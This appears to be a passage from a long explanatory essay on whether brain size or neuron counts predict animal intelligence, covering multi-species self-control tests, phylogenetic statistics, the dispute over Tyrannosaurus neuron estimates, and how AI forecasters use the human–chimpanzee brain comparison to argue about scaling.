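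*Cell type-specific connectome predicts distributed working memory activity in the mouse brain* shows why such detail matters. In its model, predicting which brain areas would stay active while information was held in memory required information about the types of cell that the connections reached. Standard measures of how strongly areas connect could not predict this activity.

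## What happens when many species take the same test

Comparing two species, such as elephants and humans, can rule out a brain measure as an explanation of intelligence, but the result may depend on which two a researcher picks. Giving many species the same test lets researchers ask which measure best predicts all their scores. Evan MacLean and colleagues did this in *The evolution of self-control* (2014), testing 567 animals of 36 species, mostly primates and other mammals, with a few birds.

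### Two tests of self-control

Both tasks measure whether an animal can hold back a response that comes easily. One is the cylinder task that ravens and parrots later took, in which the animal has to reach round the side of a transparent cylinder instead of straight towards the food inside.

The other was the A-not-B task, which comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget's research on infants in the 1950s. Piaget repeatedly hid a toy under one box while a baby watched, then hid it under a second box. Babies under ten months old kept searching under the first, according to National Geographic's *This is How You Study The Evolution of Animal Intelligence*. MacLean and colleagues used food and a row of three cups. An animal first learned to find food under cup A, at one end. It then watched the food being moved to cup C, at the other end, and made an error if it searched under cup A again. *Brain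 size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014) reports that squirrels and gerbils tended to make this error.

*The comparative science of "self-control"* reports that absolute brain volume predicted the scores best, while the size of a species' social groups was not a strong predictor. Many scientists had expected brain size relative to body size to matter more. Richard Byrne of the University of St Andrews told National Geographic that the result made sense, because a computer's power depends on its number of components, not the size of its case. But that argument supports counting neurons rather than measuring volume, since two brains of the same volume can have very different numbers of neurons.

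*Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review, reports that species with more varied diets also scored better, particularly among primates. An animal that eats many foods may often need to drop a habit that no longer works. But the review also cites the opposite result within one species: pheasants that did poorly on similar tasks had broader diets.

The Asian elephants were an exception to the link with brain volume, since they had by far the largest brains but did badly on the A-not-B task. In the Nautilus extract from her book, Herculano-Houzel suggests that the task may have bored them, or that elephants may have too few neurons in the prefrontal cortex to solve it. The second explanation depends on prefrontal neurons in particular, because elephants have more cortical neurons in total than macaques or baboons and should do better than these monkeys if the total were what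 mattered. Hope and colleagues later found that elephants coped well with a task suited to touch and smell, which is a simpler reason to distrust the low score.

*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* reanalysed the A-not-B scores by animal group and found that only monkeys and apes did significantly better than the one in three expected from guessing among three cups. The comparison included only three species of bird and six of lemurs and their relatives, so it could have detected only a large advantage over guessing in those groups. The paper also points out that MacLean and colleagues' own correlation between brain size and self-control was significant among monkeys and apes but not among other mammals (p = 0.71). A line fitted to all the species could therefore slope upwards largely because monkeys and apes have both larger brains and higher scores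 than most of the others.

### Why related species are not independent evidence

Suppose ten monkey species have large brains and high scores, and ten rodent species have small brains and low scores. Brain size and score will be strongly correlated across the 20 species. But the monkeys may all have inherited both traits from one ancestor, in which the traits could have evolved for unrelated reasons. The 20 species would then provide only one independent comparison, between monkeys and rodents.

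Phylogenetic regression corrects for this with a family tree of the species. Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, describe a version that starts from a table, V, of how similar each pair of species should be given their shared ancestry. The method then mixes V with a second table, I, which treats every species as independent:

M = λV + (1 − λ)I

The result, M, is the similarity expected between species before the brain is taken into account. The data determine λ, which lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, ancestry has no effect on M, and when it is 1, relatives are expected to resemble each other as much as the tree predicts.

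For example, if V gives two species a correlation of 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the regression uses a correlation of 0.4. If λ is 1, it uses 0.8, and the pair carries about as much information about their average as 2/(1 + 0.8), or 1.1, independent species. Dogs and wolves, which Bryer and colleagues place only 15,000 years apart, would then count as barely more than one independent species.

A standard phylogenetic regression corrects for shared ancestry but still fits a single slope across all groups, although brains in different groups scale differently. Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, argues that an older method of correcting for ancestry cannot solve this problem. Herculano-Houzel, in *Embodied (Embrained?) Cognitive Evolution, at Last!*, likewise criticises researchers who pool many groups as if correcting for ancestry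 were enough.

### Neuron counts against brain volume

In 2017 Herculano-Houzel reanalysed MacLean and colleagues' scores using neuron counts, and in a commentary the following year she called the absolute number of cortical neurons the best predictor of differences in cognitive performance between species. Bryer and colleagues cite the reanalysis as evidence that, across primates and birds, neuron number explains behaviour better than skull volume does. Crows are the main reason to expect this, because they have about as many pallial neurons as some monkeys in a far smaller head. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the number of pallial neurons is the strongest known correlate of cognitive capacity in vertebrate brains.

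Volume can mislead as a proxy for neuron count, and Herculano-Houzel gives an example. In 2001 one group of researchers used volume this way and concluded that the cortex increasingly dominates the cerebellum in larger brains. The next year another researcher took the same data, used surface area instead, and concluded that the two structures gain processing power together. Neither measure has a fixed relationship to the number of neurons across mammals. Counting neurons showed that the two structures do gain them together, whatever their size.

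Montgomery, Currie and colleagues (2018) use this last result against the reanalysis in *Ingredients for Understanding Brain and Behavioral Evolution*. If the cortex and cerebellum gain neurons together, both may contribute to ability, but the reanalysis does not account for this dependence. They also point out that "cognitive performance" here means scores on self-control tasks, which they consider an unsuitable proxy for cognition. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) add that Herculano-Houzel's earlier work on neuron counts did not correct for shared ancestry.

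Later cylinder tests on birds count against both brain size and pallial neuron count as predictors. Corvids matched apes despite having much smaller brains, and the parrots in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* scored far below corvids, although the two groups have similar numbers of pallial neurons.

### Brain size relative to body size

In 2007 Deaner and colleagues compared several brain measures with a general cognitive score for primates and found that absolute brain size predicted the score better than the encephalization quotient did. Scores of this kind combine results from many laboratory tasks. Bryer and colleagues list several, including reversal learning, in which the animal has to change its choice when the rewarded option changes, and delayed response, in which it has to wait before choosing. Primates that do well on one of these tasks tend to do well on others.

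Willemet explains that the quotient is unreliable because it assumes one curve gives the expected brain size for any mammal, when each group has its own curve. When Willemet fitted a single line to monkeys, apes and insect-eating mammals such as shrews, the largest-brained monkeys and apes had smaller brains than the line predicted, and the smallest-brained insect-eaters had larger ones. Herculano-Houzel similarly finds that dividing by body mass adds noise and favours small animals.

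Still, relative brain size sometimes predicts behaviour well. Bryer and colleagues cite studies in which it correlates with social learning, tool use, innovation and problem-solving, whereas absolute size correlates with self-control and the general cognitive score. Adjusting for body size may help show, for example, how much brain tissue an animal has beyond what its senses and muscles need. Which measure predicts better seems to depend on the behaviour researchers choose.

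### Telling larger quantities from smaller ones

Bryer and colleagues themselves studied a different ability, telling quantities apart. They combined 49 studies in which 672 animals of 33 species chose between two quantities, such as two sets of dots or two piles of food. For each species they estimated the Weber fraction, w, which is the proportional difference an animal needs to tell two quantities apart reliably. Lower values are better, since an animal with a w of 0.2 can distinguish 10 from 12, while one with a w of 0.5 needs a difference as large as 10 versus 15.

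In their model, an animal represents a number n with an error of about w × n. At w = 0.2, the error is about 2 for a pile of 10 and 10 for a pile of 50. They used the model to predict how often each animal would choose correctly, allowing for ancestry, the type of task and differences between individuals.

Birds did better than non-primate mammals and some primates. The strongest predictors of performance were neuron density in the cortex (or pallium) and the general cognitive score. Neuron density in the cerebellum also predicted performance, while relative brain size, fruit in the diet and group size had weaker effects. The number of neurons in the cerebellum had no effect, and Bryer and colleagues do not list the number of cortical neurons among the factors that predicted performance.

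This looks like good evidence for density and against number, but the test was not a fair contest between them. Bryer and colleagues had actual neuron counts for only 12 species. For the other primates they calculated the number of cortical neurons from brain mass:

cortical neurons = 37.8 million × (brain mass in grams)^0.891

They used logarithms of the neuron numbers, and the logarithm of a number calculated this way is 0.891 times the logarithm of brain mass, plus a constant, so for those primates neuron number could not predict anything that brain mass did not. They did not calculate missing densities, so they also tested density and number on different sets of species.

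The effect of cortical density comes from primates and birds, which generally have denser neurons than other mammals with brains of similar size. Density could therefore be a proxy for some other trait that the two groups share. Bryer and colleagues tested each predictor separately, so their results can't rule this out. Among the 15 primates alone, the effect of cerebellar density disappeared, while relative brain size and the number of cerebellar neurons became better predictors.

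### New feeding behaviour in birds

Caspar and colleagues know of only one study that both used measured neuron counts and corrected for ancestry when comparing species. In that study, published in 2022, Daniel Sol and colleagues measured ability by feeding innovation in the wild, such as a bird eating an unfamiliar food or getting food in a new way. Neuron counts significantly predicted innovation, which was linked to both absolute and relative measures of the brain.

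CREAF (2022), a research institute in Catalonia, reports that the number of neurons in brain areas involved in cognition mattered more than the total number. Louis Lefebvre, one of the researchers, is quoted as saying that the results help reconcile conflicting views of what brain expansion means. A bird could have more pallial neurons because its brain is large in absolute terms or because it is large for its body. If the number of these neurons is what matters, then absolute and relative brain size, the two sides of the old dispute, are both imperfect proxies for it.

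This is the best statistical evidence for neuron number, but it concerns one kind of behaviour in one class of animals. Caspar and colleagues caution that nobody has shown whether the relationship holds more widely. They consider the evidence for an outstanding role of neuron number ambiguous even in primates, whose cognition researchers have studied most.

### Predictors that rise together

Large animals tend to have large brains, and within any one group large brains tend to have more neurons. Caspar and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in the number of forebrain neurons body mass alone explains:

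| Group | Variation explained by body mass |
|---|---|
| Mammals | 78 to 82% |
| Primates | about 90% |
| Birds | 60% |
| Parrots and songbirds | about 88% |

Humans and ravens are no exceptions. Both have about as many neurons as their body mass predicts for their group.

Such close links make it hard to tell which predictor accounts for differences in test scores. When one predictor explains a share R² of the variation in another, including both in a regression multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − R²). For primates R² is 0.9, so the variance rises tenfold and the margin of error about 3.2-fold. Researchers would need about ten times as many species to match the precision possible with unrelated predictors, but few species have both neuron counts and test scores.

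Caspar and colleagues infer that some forebrain neurons serve the needs of a larger body. Male southern elephant seals, for instance, have brains averaging 1,431 g, compared with 899 g for females, but few people would expect the males to be correspondingly better at solving problems. Herculano-Houzel has argued that body mass is a poor guide to neuron number, and she is right across distant groups, since a crow has far more neurons than a reptile of the same mass. Comparing distant groups is therefore the best way to separate the predictors, but there are only a few such groups, and their brains differ in many other ways.

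Barron and Mourmourakis argue that correlations between neuron counts and cognition get weaker as researchers include more diverse animals. If neuron number were related to cognition in the same way in all animals, a wider range of counts should make the relationship easier to see. Barron and Mourmourakis propose studying how networks of neurons produce particular abilities. Their data do not settle the matter, however, because Caspar and colleagues object that the pair estimated many of their neuron numbers by problematic methods.

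### Breeding fish for larger brains

Selective breeding comes closer to an experiment than any comparison of species. Researchers breed one line of guppies, a small freshwater fish, from the parents with the largest brains and another line from those with the smallest. After a few generations, the two lines differ in brain size but share the same ancestors and surroundings. Marhounová and colleagues found in 2019 that guppies bred for larger brains also have more neurons. Caspar and colleagues cite this work, along with related experiments, as evidence that more neurons can improve performance within a species.

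Other researchers bred guppies for the size of the telencephalon, the part of the brain that contains the pallium. By the third generation, males from the large-telencephalon line did better on a self-control task than males from the small-telencephalon line. *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species* then tested third-generation females and found no difference in performance between the lines. The females' telencephalons did not yet differ in size either, so this doesn't really contradict the result in males. Individual females with a relatively larger telencephalon performed better, but so did those with a larger optic tectum, which processes vision.

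Breeding can change traits other than the one selected, since genes that enlarge the brain may also affect growth, activity or boldness. A larger forebrain also does not seem to help on every task in every fish. *Executive functions and brain morphology of male and female dominant and subordinate* reports that cichlids with smaller telencephalons and larger optic tecta were better at making a detour to reach food, while larger brains and larger cerebella were associated with better reversal learning.

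Bryer and colleagues cite a study of mice in which neuron numbers in several brain regions did not predict how well individuals did on a set of tests. Among raccoons, those that did best on a puzzle box had more cells in the hippocampus than the others, but the extra cells may have been glia rather than neurons.

### Brain size and intelligence in humans

Brain scans of healthy human volunteers show that total brain volume correlates weakly with intelligence, according to Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?* Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other explains, so even a correlation of 0.3 would leave 91% of the variation in test scores unexplained. Volume is also only a rough guide to the number of neurons in a person's brain. Caspar and colleagues cite studies that used other indirect measures of neuron number and found a moderate effect,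 which differed markedly between men and women.

A weak correlation among people does not imply a weak one among species. The range of brain sizes within a species is small, so other influences can easily hide the effect of size. Two people may differ twofold in cortical neuron count, while species differ a thousandfold. Herculano-Houzel adds that practice, environment and opportunity shape each brain. Two individuals with the same number of neurons can end up with very different abilities.

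Across species, a heavier brain structure usually has more neurons, but Herculano-Houzel reports that this correlation is absent among individual mice. Because correlations within a species can differ from those across species, a positive correlation among people is not much support for the idea that neuron counts explain differences in intelligence between species.

Montgomery and colleagues accept that a null result within a species does not refute a pattern between species, but they think the two are related. If natural selection produced the differences between species, then individuals must once have differed in partly inherited ways that affected their survival or reproduction. They would look for the conditions in which such differences still matter. The guppy experiments begin to do this, although selecting fish by brain size cannot show why larger brains would have evolved in the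 wild.

### What the scores measure

Both self-control tasks are quick and easy to run, so MacLean and colleagues could give them to many species. But the cylinder task measures motor self-regulation, which Kabadayi and colleagues place at the undemanding end of a range of abilities. Self-control in the stricter sense means turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. Apes, corvids and parrots all do well at this, even though parrots did poorly on the cylinder task.

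Fish make the same problem more obvious. *Inhibitory control in teleost fish* reports that guppies did about as well on an adapted version of the cylinder task as most of the mammals and birds in the 2014 study, though monkeys and apes did clearly better. A guppy has a tiny brain, so either the task needs few neurons or the adapted version was easier. Either way, scores on the task are weak evidence about the value of having billions more neurons. Triki and colleagues, among other researchers, infer from the abilities of fish that neuron counts alone may not determine how well animals think.

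Motivation, eyesight and ease of movement can affect scores too, as the elephants showed. If these influences were random, they would make the measured correlation with neuron number weaker than the true one. But they may favor monkeys and apes, because experimenters designed the A-not-B task for human infants, and monkeys and apes see and reach for things more as we do than other animals do. They also have more cortical neurons than most animals, so a test that happened to suit them would make neuron counts seem to predict intelligence better than they do.

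*Beyond Brain Size*, the 2018 review by Logan, Avin and colleagues that prompted Herculano-Houzel's commentary, recommends studying particular brain structures and behaviours that matter in an animal's own life. Montgomery and colleagues, defending the review, reject the search for a single best predictor because behaviour is too varied for one trait to explain. They also suspect that the search reflects a wish to rank animals against a human standard.

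Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, go further and doubt that cognition can be separated from sensing and moving. Their main example is vision. A macaque's primary visual cortex is 51% the size of a human's, but the visual areas that process signals further are only 14% the size of a human's. In humans those areas also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers, so it is unclear whether their neurons count as visual or cognitive. If no boundary exists between the two, it is a mistake to subtract the neurons thought only to run the body, as Hart and colleagues tried to do for elephants.

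Barton and Barrett make a good case against treating a neuron count as a measure of general intelligence in every animal, but their argument does not rule out comparing species. The general cognitive score for primates combines quite different tasks, and Bryer and colleagues found that it also predicts how well primates judge quantities, which was not part of the score. Some primates therefore seem to do better than others on a wide range of tests. Nobody has established the same for birds or for mammals in general. Caspar and colleagues expect larger comparisons, such as those planned by the ManyBirds Project, to show how far neuron counts explain such differences.

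## Estimating the intelligence of Tyrannosaurus from its neurons

If cognitive ability depends on the number of neurons in the forebrain, researchers should be able to estimate an extinct animal's abilities by estimating how many neurons it had. Herculano-Houzel (2022), in *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons*, tried this with theropods, the mostly carnivorous dinosaurs from which birds descend. She concluded that the telencephalon of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which contains the pallium, had about as many neurons as a baboon's. According to ScienceAlert, the final version of the paper, from January 2023, attributes "macaque- or baboon-like cognition" to the animal. She added on social media that it had enough neurons to build tools and lived long enough to build a culture.

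Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2024), in *How smart was T. rex?*, rejected both Herculano-Houzel's estimate of 3.3 billion neurons and her conclusions about behaviour. They estimated that the number could be as low as 133 million.

### From braincase to brain

Brains rarely fossilise, but the bone around them often does. Researchers scan this bone to build an endocast, a model of the space inside it. Caspar and colleagues used endocasts from three adult *Tyrannosaurus*, with volumes of 314, 382 and 414 ml excluding the olfactory bulbs and spinal cord. A millilitre of brain weighs about a gram, so brains that filled these cavities would have weighed about 314 to 414 g.

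How much of the cavity the brain filled is far less certain. A bird's brain fills nearly all of it, but in a large alligator most of the space holds membranes, blood vessels and fluid. Herculano-Houzel's main estimate uses a brain mass of 343 g, which assumes that the brain filled the braincase. She also gave results for a 202 g brain and, according to Sciworthy, acknowledged that this assumption could overestimate the brain's size.

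Many earlier studies assumed that dinosaur brains filled half the brain cavity. Caspar and colleagues traced this figure to one green iguana, probably not fully grown, and a visual estimate for the tuatara, a lizard-like reptile whose brain is now known to fill only 30%. They instead used 31% and 42%, based on adult American alligators, which gives *Tyrannosaurus* a brain of 97 to 174 g. They did so mainly because they saw no sign that the *Tyrannosaurus* brain pressed against the bone, whereas endocasts of the most bird-like theropods, such as *Velociraptor*, show the contours of the brain and its blood vessels. Other researchers have proposed that the *Tyrannosaurus* brain filled 57% or even all of the cavity.

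The next step is to work out how much of the brain was telencephalon. Herculano-Houzel assumed the same proportions as in living birds, but birds have an unusually large telencephalon. Caspar and colleagues therefore made a second set of estimates for one specimen, using a three-dimensional reconstruction of its telencephalon.

### Bird rule or reptile rule

Estimating neuron count from brain mass requires a scaling rule from living animals, and the estimate depends heavily on which animals are used. A goldcrest (a tiny songbird), a short-tailed shrew and a painted turtle all have brains of about 0.37 g, but the goldcrest has 164 million neurons, the shrew 59 million and the turtle 14 million.

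Caspar and colleagues fitted one rule to living reptiles and another to living birds, leaving out the group that includes parrots and songbirds, whose neurons are especially dense. Their results amount to:

- reptile rule: telencephalic neurons = 12.3 million × (brain mass in grams)^0.655
- bird rule: telencephalic neurons = 41.9 million × (brain mass in grams)^0.717

For a brain of 118 g, the reptile rule gives 280 million neurons and the bird rule gives 1.28 billion, or 4.6 times as many. The dispute over how much of the braincase the brain filled matters less. Assuming 100% instead of 31% raises the count only 2.2- or 2.3-fold, because both rules have exponents below 1. The differences in volume between the three endocasts change the count about 1.2-fold.

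| Basis of the estimate | Reptile rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| Herculano-Houzel, 343 g brain | 446 million | 3.3 billion |
| Herculano-Houzel, 202 g brain | 322 million | 2.2 billion |
| Caspar and colleagues, 97 to 174 g brain | 246 to 361 million | 1.1 to 1.7 billion |
| Caspar and colleagues, reconstructed telencephalon | 133 to 166 million | 0.99 to 1.25 billion |

The highest estimate is 25 times the lowest. Even the lower estimates under the bird rule are within the macaque range of 0.8 to 1.7 billion neurons, while those under the reptile rule are well below it.

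Herculano-Houzel chose between the rules by comparing brain mass with body mass. In her data, theropods followed the same relationship between the two as birds, so she inferred that they were warm-blooded and applied the bird rule. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* gives some support for this approach. It counted neurons in 107 species of reptile and 37 of bird, and found that birds have brains about six times as large as expected for a reptile of the same body mass, and that their neurons are also more densely packed.

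With smaller brain estimates, *Tyrannosaurus* looks more like a reptile. Caspar and colleagues' curves predict a brain of about 110 g for a 6.4-tonne reptile and 710 g for a bird of that weight. They estimate 118 to 160 g for a *Tyrannosaurus* of that weight, close to the reptile figure, while Herculano-Houzel's 343 g is between the reptile and bird figures. The assumption about how much of the braincase the brain filled therefore affects both the brain mass and the choice between the reptile and bird rules.

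The method can also give inconsistent results for nearly identical animals. Herculano-Houzel's data included two species of *Rhamphorhynchus*, a flying reptile, that palaeontologists had long since merged into a single species. She classified one of the two as warm-blooded and the other as cold-blooded.

Caspar and colleagues have a similar problem with extrapolation. The heaviest bird in their comparison of brain and body mass weighed 120 kg and the heaviest reptile 71 kg, while their *Tyrannosaurus* specimens weighed roughly 5.5 to 8 tonnes. They point out that brains become much smaller relative to the body in whales that weigh several tonnes. If the same happened in giant theropods, *Tyrannosaurus* could have had a small brain for its body but neurons packed as densely as a bird's.

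Caspar and colleagues still prefer the reptile rule, partly because the brain appears to have been shaped more like a crocodile's than a bird's. They also argue that warm-blooded animals don't necessarily have dense neurons. Mammals other than monkeys and apes have a forebrain neuron density only moderately higher than that of reptiles, and some cold-blooded fish seem to match the density of songbirds and parrots. But nobody knows when the ancestors of birds acquired their dense neurons, so Caspar and colleagues do not rule out the higher count.

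### From neurons to behaviour

Even a reliable count would not justify the claims about behaviour. Giraffes have about 1.7 billion telencephalic neurons, which is more than tool-using capuchin monkeys have and as many as the macaques with the highest counts. Researchers have barely studied giraffe cognition, but few would assume from this number alone that giraffes think like macaques. Caspar and colleagues point out that a giraffe has a much larger body for its neurons to serve.

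Tool use corresponds especially poorly to neuron counts. By a strict definition, it occurs in only 9 genera of birds and 20 of primates. Among crows and their relatives, only the New Caledonian crow and the Hawaiian crow are known to make and use tools in the wild. Both live on remote islands and have unusually straight beaks. Most of their relatives have similar brains but do not use tools in the wild, while some ants use tools with very few neurons. Whether a species uses tools seems to depend heavily on whether it needs them, and *Tyrannosaurus* probably didn't need them, given its jaws and teeth.

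Fossils provide evidence of when *Tyrannosaurus* matured and how long it lived, though not of how well it solved problems. In living birds and mammals, species with more pallial neurons tend to mature later and live longer. Herculano-Houzel used this relationship to predict that *Tyrannosaurus* matured at 4 to 5 years and lived for 42 to 49. But the youngest specimen found with the tissue that female birds use to store calcium for eggshells was 15 years old. If *Tyrannosaurus* matured at half its adult size, as alligators do, it would have matured at about 12. The oldest specimen examined so far was 33, which does not exclude a longer lifespan.

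Replacing Herculano-Houzel's neuron count with a lower one would make the predicted age at maturity less accurate, because fewer neurons imply earlier maturity. So the relationship itself seems not to hold for *Tyrannosaurus*. Caspar and colleagues also applied it to *Apatosaurus*, a plant-eater of more than 30 tonnes, and got maturity at 2.2 years and a lifespan of 24.5 years, which they consider impossible. Herculano-Houzel would not accept that test, because she regards *Apatosaurus* as cold-blooded and the relationship comes from warm-blooded animals.

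She stands by her research. According to VocabFire's *Scientists Argue over Intelligence of T. Rex* (2024), she replied that she had studied the relationship between brain and body size in living relatives of theropods, such as ostriches and chickens. However, the dispute is over whether *Tyrannosaurus* was similar enough to those relatives for the same scaling rule to apply.

### Jensen and colleagues' defence of neuron counts

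Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like*, called Herculano-Houzel's view "somewhat reductive", but also disagreed with Caspar and colleagues' claim that researchers would learn little about dinosaur cognition from neuron numbers even if they could estimate them. Jensen and colleagues wanted both sides to pay more attention to what cognition is for, and to use experiments on living animals.

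They put particular weight on the shift from cold-blooded to warm-blooded animals. A warm-blooded animal needs far more food. According to the endothermic brain hypothesis, this favoured brains that could run mental simulations to search for food more efficiently, and larger brains and more densely packed neurons evolved as part of the same change. If so, a warm-blooded *Tyrannosaurus* should have differed cognitively from living reptiles, and alligators would be a poor guide to its brain.

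Caspar and colleagues replied in December 2025 that the idea is sound in theory but has little support from fossils. Ceratosaurs, another group of theropods, were probably warm-blooded for around 150 million years and still had small, simple brains at the end. Marked brain enlargement appears only in the mammal lineage, coelurosaurs and probably flying reptiles. Coelurosaurs include both birds and *Tyrannosaurus*, which supports Jensen and colleagues' case, but the telencephalon of *Tyrannosaurus* was only modestly enlarged.

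The two teams also disagree about how good the evidence from living animals is. Jensen and colleagues consider forebrain neuron counts the best available brain-based guide to cognitive ability and cite 16 articles in support. Caspar and colleagues reply that none of the 16 used neuron counts directly and that most emphasise relative brain size. After the new count for the minke whale, they also withdrew their own 2024 argument that some dolphins have far more cortical neurons than humans without being more intelligent.

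They also caution against assuming that a low neuron count means simple behaviour. Crocodiles and turtles can navigate long distances, some living reptiles have complex social lives, and several small-brained fish match primates on particular tests. The reptile rule therefore does not show that *Tyrannosaurus* was unintelligent.

According to the reply, both teams agree that neuron counts correlate too loosely with cognitive performance to infer the behaviour of an extinct species. They also agree that nobody can accurately estimate how much of the braincase the brain filled in most dinosaurs, or reliably infer neuron density from relative brain size. Jensen and colleagues still think neuron counts would be informative if researchers could obtain them.

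### Why a correlation predicts one species poorly

A correlation across species describes an average tendency, and individual species can be far from it. Suppose neuron counts had a correlation of 0.8 with cognitive ability, which would be very strong. They would explain 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in ability, and the standard deviation of the remaining scatter would be √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 times the original. Knowing a species' exact neuron count would therefore narrow the range of plausible abilities by only 40%.

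Studying more species does not remove this scatter. In an ordinary regression, the standard error of a prediction for one new species is:

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

Here s is the typical distance of species from the fitted line, n is the number of species studied, x is the new species' value on the predictor, x̄ is the average value among the species studied, and S is the sum of their squared differences from that average. As n grows, the second and third terms shrink, but the 1 remains. So a researcher can be almost certain that ability rises with neuron count on average and still not know how able a particular species is.

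The third term grows as the new species gets further from the average, so extrapolation makes the prediction less certain. But the formula assumes that the same straight line continues beyond the data, so it leaves out the main uncertainty for *Tyrannosaurus*, which is whether it belongs to a group with a different line.

Gardner, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, used a method that also uses a species' place on the family tree. It starts with the value on the fitted line and adjusts it according to how far the species' relatives are from that line. In simulations, its predictions from a weak correlation of 0.25 were about as accurate as those from an ordinary equation with a correlation of 0.75. The margin of error was small for species with close relatives in the data and grew with the time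 since a species had separated from its relatives.

For *Tyrannosaurus*, the method gave about 378 million telencephalic neurons, with a 95% prediction interval of roughly 100 million to 1.3 billion. This interval already assumes the reptile relationship and a brain that filled 31% of the braincase. Under the bird relationship, *Tyrannosaurus* would be outside the range of the bird data. Gardner and colleagues agree that exceptional intelligence is unlikely but consider it unclear which relationship applies.

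The same approach would be much more reliable for an unstudied species of crow, because researchers have counted neurons in several close relatives and tested their behaviour. *Tyrannosaurus* has no close living relatives. Its ancestors separated from those of crocodiles about 250 million years ago, and living birds, though more closely related to it, have very different brains and weigh at most a small fraction as much.

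## How much scale explains between chimpanzees and humans

*Tyrannosaurus* has no close living relatives, but humans do, so researchers can compare human brains and behaviour directly with those of chimpanzees. Some people who forecast AI treat this comparison as evidence that making a system larger can make it far more capable. Their argument has three steps:

1. A human brain is roughly a chimpanzee's brain enlarged threefold.
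2. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, including science and engineering.
3. Scale alone can therefore bring large gains, and AI developers can enlarge their systems by much more than threefold.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that humans, with about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and six times as much prefrontal cortex, get more than four times the practical return on their intelligence. He warns in a footnote against drawing the obvious conclusion about hardware. He also compared humans with chimpanzees in a 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, which *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* cites as an example of how people picture the gap between humans and a future superhuman AI.

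Carl Shulman, who also studies the future of AI, likens humans' larger brains and longer learning time to the extra computing power that developers devote to AI, according to buwilliams's interview summary, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes a related argument that AI might improve suddenly, because our ancestors went from ape-like abilities to language and science in a short time by evolutionary standards.

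### A scaled-up primate brain

Most of the evidence for the first step comes from Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues. In her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution*, she argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Azevedo and colleagues counted 86 billion neurons in the human brain in 2009, about as many as expected for a primate brain of that size. Humans also have the usual primate ratio of neurons to other cells and the usual mammalian ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons. The cortex makes up 75.5% of the human brain and 73% of the chimpanzee brain.

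The chapter estimates that the whole chimpanzee brain has 28 billion neurons and the gorilla brain 33 billion, so humans would have about three times as many as chimpanzees. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size. Herculano-Houzel suggests that the human brain looks so large for our body size because great apes evolved unusually large bodies, not because our brain is abnormal.

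The picture is less tidy for the cortex alone. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues list cortical counts for several primates next to predictions from this equation:

cortical neurons = 27.4 million × (brain mass in grams)^0.933

| Species | Brain mass | Predicted cortical neurons | Listed as actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.9 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 3.0 billion | 2.9 billion |
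| Orangutan | 422 g | 7.7 billion | none |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 8.2 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| Gorilla | 574 g | 10.3 billion | none |
| Human | 1,460 g | 24.5 billion | 16.3 billion |

The equation works well for monkeys but predicts about 50% more neurons in humans than researchers counted. The prediction is higher than even the largest of the three averages reported for the human cortex, 21 billion. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues describe 16 billion as the expected number for a primate with a cortex the size of ours, but their own curve for cortical mass gives about 22 billion for a human cortex of 1,230 g.

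Humans seem to have fewer cortical neurons than a chimpanzee brain scaled up to human size would have. A human brain has 3.3 times the mass of a chimpanzee's but only 2 to 2.7 times as many cortical neurons, depending on which chimpanzee figure is right. If synapse density is constant among primates, the ratio of human to chimpanzee synapses should be higher than the ratio of neurons, and roughly equal to the ratio of grey matter volumes.

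The chimpanzee figures are weak. The source given for the 6 to 7 billion neurons listed as actual is a study that counted cells only in the visual cortex. The other figures are predictions from the primate rule, so they can't be used to test whether great apes follow it. In SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved*, the anthropologist Robert Barton accepted that primates have densely packed neurons, but wanted more data before believing that they also gain neurons faster than other mammals as their brains grow. At that time Herculano-Houzel had studied about a dozen of several hundred primate species.

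Larger primate brains are also organised differently. The neuroscientist Jon Kaas told SAPIENS that the cortex has about 100 specialised areas in a small primate such as a galago, 170 in a marmoset, 270 in a macaque and 360 in a human. Rodents have about 40 whatever their size. Larger primate brains therefore normally have more division of labour, and anyone arguing from scale has to count this as one of scale's effects.

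Some parts of the brain may have grown more than others. Yudkowsky's sixfold figure implies that the prefrontal cortex did. However, Scientific American's *Gorillas Agree* reports that Katerina Semendeferi and colleagues found human frontal lobes to be no larger than expected for a primate brain of our size. Both claims can be true, because the prefrontal cortex is only part of the frontal lobes.

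### Sutskever's graph of brains and bodies

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, used human evolution to make a different argument while accepting an award at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in December 2024. He predicted that pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, would end as a source of progress (Dastin, 2024). His reason was that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to learn from.

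He then showed a graph of brain mass against body mass. According to *An observation on self-play*, most animals lay along one line, while hominids, meaning humans and extinct relatives such as Neanderthals, lay along a steeper one. In the transcript that xiyuanyang-code published in *Pre-Training Is Dead*, he called this an example of "biology figuring out some kind of different scaling". He took it as a hint that AI researchers might also find scaling laws different from the one they had been using.

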